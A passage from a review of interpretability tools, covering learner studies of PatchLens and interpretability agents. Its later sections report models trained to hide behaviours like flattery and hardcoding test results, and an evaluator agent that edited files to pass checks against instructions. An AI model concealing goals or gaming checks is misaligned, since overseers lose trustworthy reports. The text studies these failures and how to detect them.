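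The developers turned down two requests. Two students found the screen crowded, but the developers kept the dense grid because it shows how a prediction develops across the layers. They also decided against letting users patch several places at once, to keep the method simple for learners.

### The experiment

For the experiment, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people with no formal background in AI through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, the most widely used interactive tool for learning about transformers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page that runs GPT-2 in the browser and shows how text flows through the parts of the model. Users can enter their own text, open a part to see its calculations, and adjust how the model chooses the next token, but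 they can't patch activations.

Of the 61 people in the final sample, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer. The median session took 54 minutes, including the questionnaires. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people who had finished the study, four of them because they kept changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified.

After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. They took no test beforehand, so the scores allow a comparison between the groups but don't show how much anyone learned. Either tool had to be able to prepare people for the questions, so none required reading a logit lens or interpreting a patch. The experiment therefore can't show whether PatchLens users understood the two methods they had used.

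### Why the knowledge result is inconclusive

PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, a difference of 1.22. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a Transformer Explainer advantage of more than a fifth of the test.

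A study's power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between samples. For the usual target of 80 per cent power,

smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions, which gives the 2.2 that Lincroft and colleagues report. If the true difference were one question, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 300 participants.

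Lincroft and colleagues claim neither that the tools differ nor that they teach equally well. To show that they teach equally well, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference doesn't matter, then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of one question in either direction, this interval would not fit, since it extends to 2.78. The researchers can rule out a large advantage for PatchLens, but not for Transformer Explainer.

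The size of the gap also depends on which questions and participants are counted. One question asked what changes inside a model when the user adds examples to the prompt, and all four answers referred to the model's weights. Transformer Explainer teaches the term "weights", but the PatchLens activities don't use it. Without this question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. With all 13 questions and the six people who had been excluded, it shrinks to 0.54. Transformer Explainer's users did better in every version of the analysis, but they had also started out more interested in learning about AI.

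PatchLens users answered fewer questions correctly than the other group (57 per cent compared with 67 per cent) but rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30). The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance, but it is still a reason to be careful with studies that measure learning only by asking people how much they understood.

### What participants tried and what they found hard

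The groups differed most clearly in the prompts they typed. Of the 32 people using PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 using Transformer Explainer. Most prompts in the Transformer Explainer group continued the tool's default sentence.

Part of this difference comes from how the tools work. Transformer Explainer displays an example when it opens, and nine people never ran a prompt. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each activity suggests trying a new one. The result is good evidence that people will experiment when a tool encourages them to, but it doesn't show that access to the model's internals made them more curious.

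Many of the new prompts reused a pattern from the tutorial. One tutorial activity has the model complete a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly named earlier. The model has to guess, because the colour isn't in the prompt. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite pet and with their mother's name. Another stated a favourite colour in the prompt and then asked the model for it. Fourteen people made up their own series of arithmetic examples. These participants had learned to apply a form of question to new subjects, but not necessarily to design a different kind of experiment.

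PatchLens users also reported less mental demand, with a median of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8. Lincroft and colleagues express the difference as Cliff's delta, which for two people drawn at random, one from each group, is

δ = P(the PatchLens user reports more demand) − P(the PatchLens user reports less)

The value was −0.38, with an interval from −0.61 to −0.12. This was the only one of the four measures of experience with a clear difference. The p-value was 0.009, which would remain below 0.05 after a standard correction for testing four measures. But the tools teach different things, and PatchLens introduces almost none of the field's vocabulary, so its material may have been easier. Both groups rated their sessions as demanding, and both tools scored below 68 on the SUS. PatchLens scored 59.1, higher than in the pilot, but the pilot had different participants and a different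 setting.

In their written answers, the two groups described different difficulties:

| Difficulty | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or carrying out an action in the interface | 11 | 3 |
| Understanding what the display means | 12 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge | 3 | 13 |
| Explicit statements of confusion | 2 | 10 |

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users found the interface hard, while Transformer Explainer users found the material hard. The second row complicates this, because someone who doesn't understand what a layer or a cell stands for may be struggling with the model as much as with the interface. The counts are also uncertain, because the answers were short and the two people who sorted them often disagreed at first. Their agreement score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they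 settled their differences by discussion.

### Other experiments with learners

In an earlier comparison, published in 2026, Cho and colleagues gave 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI their tool, Transformer Explainer, a blog post or a video. The tool's users answered 73.3 per cent of seven questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, which is another example of self-ratings that don't match test results.

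Two choices weaken this result. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which checked only whether their tool was better and so halved the p-values. Both were 0.021, so ordinary two-sided tests would have given about 0.04. They also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, for reasons such as failing simple questions about the material or spending too little time on it. Because these checks came after random assignment, they may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

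An interactive format doesn't always help. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested interactive tutorials on four AI topics with 605 people, who either used the interactive version, read the same content as a PDF, or had no tutorial. In the tutorial on language models, users could blank out a word in a sentence and see which words a model would fill in. Scores on the other three topics generally rose, but scores on language models fell somewhat in all three groups.

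Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about than the other topics. Lincroft and colleagues argue that the problem may be what the tutorial shows, and that learners might do better if they could see the model's internal state. But the group without a tutorial also declined, which neither explanation accounts for. The questions after the tutorial may have been harder than those before it, or the decline may be due to chance, because each group had only about 50 people on this topic.

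There is less evidence for other teaching tools. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents prepared animations of how models work and describes the response of high-school students at outreach events only as "generally positive".

### People learning the research tools

The experiments used simplified tools, and most participants had no plans to do interpretability research. The trainees at ARENA, a London programme for people moving into technical AI safety work, are more like future researchers. In May and June 2026, ARENA taught 26 people, selected from 571 applicants partly for their programming skills. Twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one. They spent one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, with exercises on TransformerLens, SAEs and attribution graphs.

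The trainees' average rating of their competence in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 out of 10. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose more, from 4.3 to 7.9. Several found the pace more intense than in the other weeks, and some said they had completed only about half of the material. So a week of full-time teaching was too short for some strong programmers to cover the main research tools.

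These figures come from surveys before and after the course. ARENA had no comparison group and didn't report testing whether trainees could, for example, find a circuit and check it. Its impact report also doesn't identify which tools slowed trainees down, so the complaints about pace could concern the software, the mathematics or the length of the exercises.

Experts from other fields know the concept they want to study but not the methods. In a spring 2026 course, Northeastern University (2026) put PhD students from other disciplines in teams with computer-science students and an experienced mentor. The teams had a semester to produce a research paper. They used the logit lens in the first full week, but didn't reach activation patching until the fifth or circuits until the eighth.

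One exercise in the Northeastern University course addresses the difficulty the philosophy students had with drawing conclusions. Students receive a logit-lens observation and several alternative explanations for it, such as an effect of how the model splits words into tokens. They must design an experiment to distinguish each alternative from the main hypothesis. The university also invited students to join a study of what they learned, but no results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

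### Which difficulties researchers may share

Some of the workshop's problems are clearly specific to beginners. Researchers who have built a transformer know that it makes a prediction at every position, know how a base model differs from a chatbot, and are used to reading heatmaps. A tool for them can leave out most of PatchLens's introduction.

The difficulty of writing prompts is more likely to carry over to experienced researchers, because it comes partly from the method. Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in the right way and produce different answers, whoever writes them. Experience helps people notice a bad pair, but making a good one still takes work. Even CircuitKIT's developers lost part of a dataset to mismatched pairs. A tool that checks prompts before an experiment would probably help both newcomers and experienced researchers.

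The workshop participant had too many graphs to look through. Researchers also have many results to manage, but their problem may be different. A researcher who patches every layer and position for many prompt pairs gets more results than anyone could look at, and will summarise them with code. The harder part may then be keeping track of which model, prompts and settings produced each summary. This is a plausible guess, but the workshop provides no evidence for it.

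The SemanticLens sessions give some evidence of how experts judge what a result proves. One participant said a successful correction was proof, but most mentioned limits to their conclusions without being asked. Experts may therefore be more cautious than newcomers but still benefit from a reminder of such limits next to the result. Nobody has tested whether these reminders change the conclusions either group draws.

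Studies of newcomers can't reveal the problems that a simplified tool hides. PatchLens users never have to choose which activations to save, update a library, or work out why a hook reads the wrong value. Problems with these tasks appear in software tests and issue trackers, but a study of PatchLens would miss them however many people took part.

Features that help beginners can hinder researchers. Patching one place at a time keeps the method clear for learners, but researchers need to test many places before generalising. A drag-and-drop interface removes the need to program, but some users of the European NDIF service worried that hiding the details would make results harder to reproduce.

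Researchers could compare the two groups directly by giving them the same puzzling result, such as a patch that leaves the answer unchanged, and recording what people in each group check, how long they take and whether they find the cause. The interviews planned at Northeastern also include interpretability researchers and people from other disciplines, but they can only show which difficulties each group remembers and chooses to mention.

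## What happens when AI agents use the tools

An interpretability agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses interpretability experiments and calls ordinary software tools to run them and return the results. Work that took researchers hours now takes minutes, so a group can run the same agent hundreds of times with and without a tool. Agents also log every call, so researchers can look up what a tool returned before the agent reached a wrong conclusion.

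An agent is an imperfect stand-in for a human user. It can read a list of 500 features without getting tired, but it may ignore a tool that a person would try first. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents and researchers get stuck at the same points. The results also go out of date quickly, because most come from models released in 2025 or early 2026, and more capable models have since succeeded them.

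### One agent at work

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent starts from a circuit that researchers have already found and works out what each component does. It has four tools: the logit lens, activation patching, a readout of where an attention head attends, and a function that lists a prompt's tokens with their positions.

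The paper includes part of the log for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming who receives something. The agent went through these steps:

1. **Read the results.** The software had already run the logit lens and the attention readout on ten prompts. In one, Gregory was the giver, and the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph".
2. **Propose hypotheses.** The agent listed five. For example, the head might find the recipient of a gift, the person who isn't acting, or whoever comes first in the sentence.
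3. **Choose experiments.** To tell these apart, the agent wrote prompts with "talked to" instead of "gave", swapped the names, added a third person and patched the head's activation.
4. **Revise.** It read the new results and repeated the second and third steps.
5. **Conclude.** It decided that the head attends to the person who hasn't acted and promotes that name. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16.

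The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Its conclusion is close to the published one, which is that this component is a "name mover" head.

The log also contains an apparent mistake. The agent requested the attention at position 10 in three new prompts, intending to get the last word of each. If every word and full stop is one token, the first prompt has eleven tokens and the others have ten, so position 10 can't be the last word in all three. The agent had a tool for looking up positions, but a tool that accepted "the last token" instead of a number would have prevented the problem.

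### Why matching published explanations is a weak test

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that earlier researchers had explained. The smallest, in GPT-2 Small, uses 8 attention heads to complete acronyms. The largest, in LLaMA-7B, uses 64 heads to track which object is in which box. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published description. The explanations agreed with the published work often enough to look competitive.

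A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in one pass. Either letting an agent choose the experiments adds little on these tasks, or the score doesn't measure what it adds.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without tools, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles. It had not mentioned knowing this while analysing the circuit, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so the memorisation was hard to detect from the logs. Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit but guessed a similar mechanism from a single example prompt.

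To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The IOI scores barely changed at first but dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores, because a model that only recited the paper would have been unaffected by the noise. At lower noise, where the scores stayed stable, Claude may have either recognised the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

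A score based on agreement with published accounts counts disagreements as errors by the agent, but in some of them the agent may have been right. The published account of IOI in Pythia-160M describes head 6 in layer 2 as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them.

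Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. This gives a distance between every pair of heads, and each head then gets a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the head fits its group well, and a negative score means it would fit better in another group. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the published groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28. The agent found some of the structure, but less than the human researchers had. The score measures only whether heads belong together, so a well-formed group could still have the wrong description.

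### Where the experiments go wrong

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided memorised answers by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. One outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The researchers wrote a correct description of each of the 163 components in the 84 circuits.

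The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes a plan, specifying which result would refute the hypothesis. It then writes and runs the code. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to a limit of three. Finally, it gives each component one of five role labels and a short description, and infers what the whole circuit does.

| Model | Correct role labels | Description score (0–1) | Circuits with the correct task | Code runs without errors | Quality of test plans (0–2) |
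|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B (2025) | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The agents' scores on role labels overstate their ability. One label applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 per cent. The description scores are a better guide to whether a researcher could use the explanation.

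In a sample of 17 components, the three commercial models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests more often covered only part of the hypothesis. In one case, an agent claimed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then ran a test that didn't check whether the MLP combined anything. When no hypothesis survived, HyVE kept the last one as a tentative answer.

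Many of the agents' coding errors would be familiar to human users. They used arrays of the wrong shape, misused TransformerLens functions and miscounted positions because of the extra token at the start of a prompt. Khan and colleagues suggest that functions that are harder to misuse would help. Such functions would probably help researchers too.

An agent can also give the right answer without running an experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also using Sonnet 4.6 but without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the circuit's task as often as HyVE did, about 77 per cent of the time. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the model in four. Someone who read only the answers couldn't tell which ones were based on causal evidence.

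The ranking changed on a naturally trained model. The agents described the ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Sonnet's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component affected the answer. This is a single circuit, but it shows that an agent that scores well on small synthetic models may not do well on naturally trained ones.

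### Whether interpretability tools help an agent

Neither of these studies measured how well an agent does without access to activations, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without it in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

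The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote up to 100 varied text openings, the target continued them, and the agent read the results, without any use of activations. SAE features and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

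Tools that use the model's internals raised average success on the easiest group of targets from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the targets with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse.

Some tools that failed to help the agent had done well on their own. To test a tool alone, the researchers had a model make ten guesses from the tool's output, or had a judge who knew the hidden behaviour look for strong evidence of it. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference a "tool-to-agent gap" and found three likely reasons for it:

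- **The agent doesn't use the tool, or uses it badly.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it.
- **The output leads the agent astray.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.
- **The agent doesn't see what the evidence means.** One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

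The third reason also applies to human users of feature dashboards. A feature looks informative to someone who already knows the answer, so a developer who judges a tool on cases where they know the answer will overestimate how much it helps someone who doesn't.

SAEs had one clear success, on a target that opposed AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that don't use activations each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

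Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been too weak to make good use of the tools. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) limited the agent to writing down a rule. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules about ten pieces of information. For example, the answer might be yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, received ten decisions, with or without one tool's output, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1, also from 2025, then applied that rule to 90 new cases.

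When the researchers had trained a model to explain its rule truthfully, asking it for the explanation worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When the model gave a false explanation or none, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The researchers' analysis suggests that the outputs of these unsuccessful tools mostly reflected the information the model had read rather than the information that determined its answer. For example, a feature for "low oversight" may activate strongly whether or not the model's rule uses oversight.

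Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

I is the information about the model's answer that the tool's output adds to the example decisions and the model's own explanation. If the examples and explanation already reveal the rule, I is close to zero and even a perfect tool can't help much. A study that doesn't include the option of asking the model may therefore credit a tool with information that was available without it.

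Activation oracles, a newer type of tool, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 finding that these oracles bring agents no clear gains. More training data may not improve them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), whose agents included the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, reports that extra synthetic data made an oracle for Qwen3-8B no more helpful than the released version.

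### What running the code again reveals

Agents can also check finished research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a report, runs the code behind it and tests whether the findings hold elsewhere. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. The paper dates from February 2026, so the underlying model is at least that old.

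In one project, an agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the human reviewer missed. The report didn't mention this, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the original value.

Some projects also had missing or broken files. One human-written project described tests of how well a method resists attacks but didn't include the code for them. Another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. In a project on IOI, an agent reported that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis, although the circuit had retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

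More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The checks also covered faults such as repeated code, and a project counted as failing if it failed one item in any of three runs, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the conclusions were wrong. Agents produced two thirds of the projects, so the figure is weak evidence about published research.

The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, and 51 that they had not. In one of the 20 it missed, an agent had presented a result from a single translation task as if it were the average over all tasks. The evaluator agreed with the reviewers more than 80 per cent of the time when it could run the code, compared with about 45 per cent for versions that couldn't. The comparison isn't independent, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only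 one reviewer.

### Less work, or different work

The argument that agents remove the labour bottleneck depends on their speed. Human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the evaluator usually needed less than half an hour for agents' projects and about an hour for human ones. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls across the six circuits, far more experiments than a small team would want to run by hand.

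Somebody still has to decide whether to believe the results. Reading that log at one minute per call would take about 106 hours, or more than two and a half weeks of full-time work. A researcher could read a sample instead, but might then miss a wrong token position in one call, which can undermine a whole explanation.

Agents can do some of this checking, but their checks can also go wrong. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that it could mark a check as passed, despite instructions not to. The researchers restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes, but it still sometimes changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. They propose that agents do the checks that require running code, while people judge a project's interpretation and scope.

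The evidence from these models suggests that agents have moved much of the work from running experiments to checking them. Better models will probably write code that fails less often and use their tools better. The main difficulty will remain, because a newly discovered circuit has no published explanation or known program to compare with. A more capable agent may also write more convincing explanations when it is wrong.

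Tool developers can make checking easier by keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible for human review, as Khan and colleagues recommend. A researcher could then see at once whether an explanation passed a test or was just the agent's last hypothesis before it ran out of attempts.
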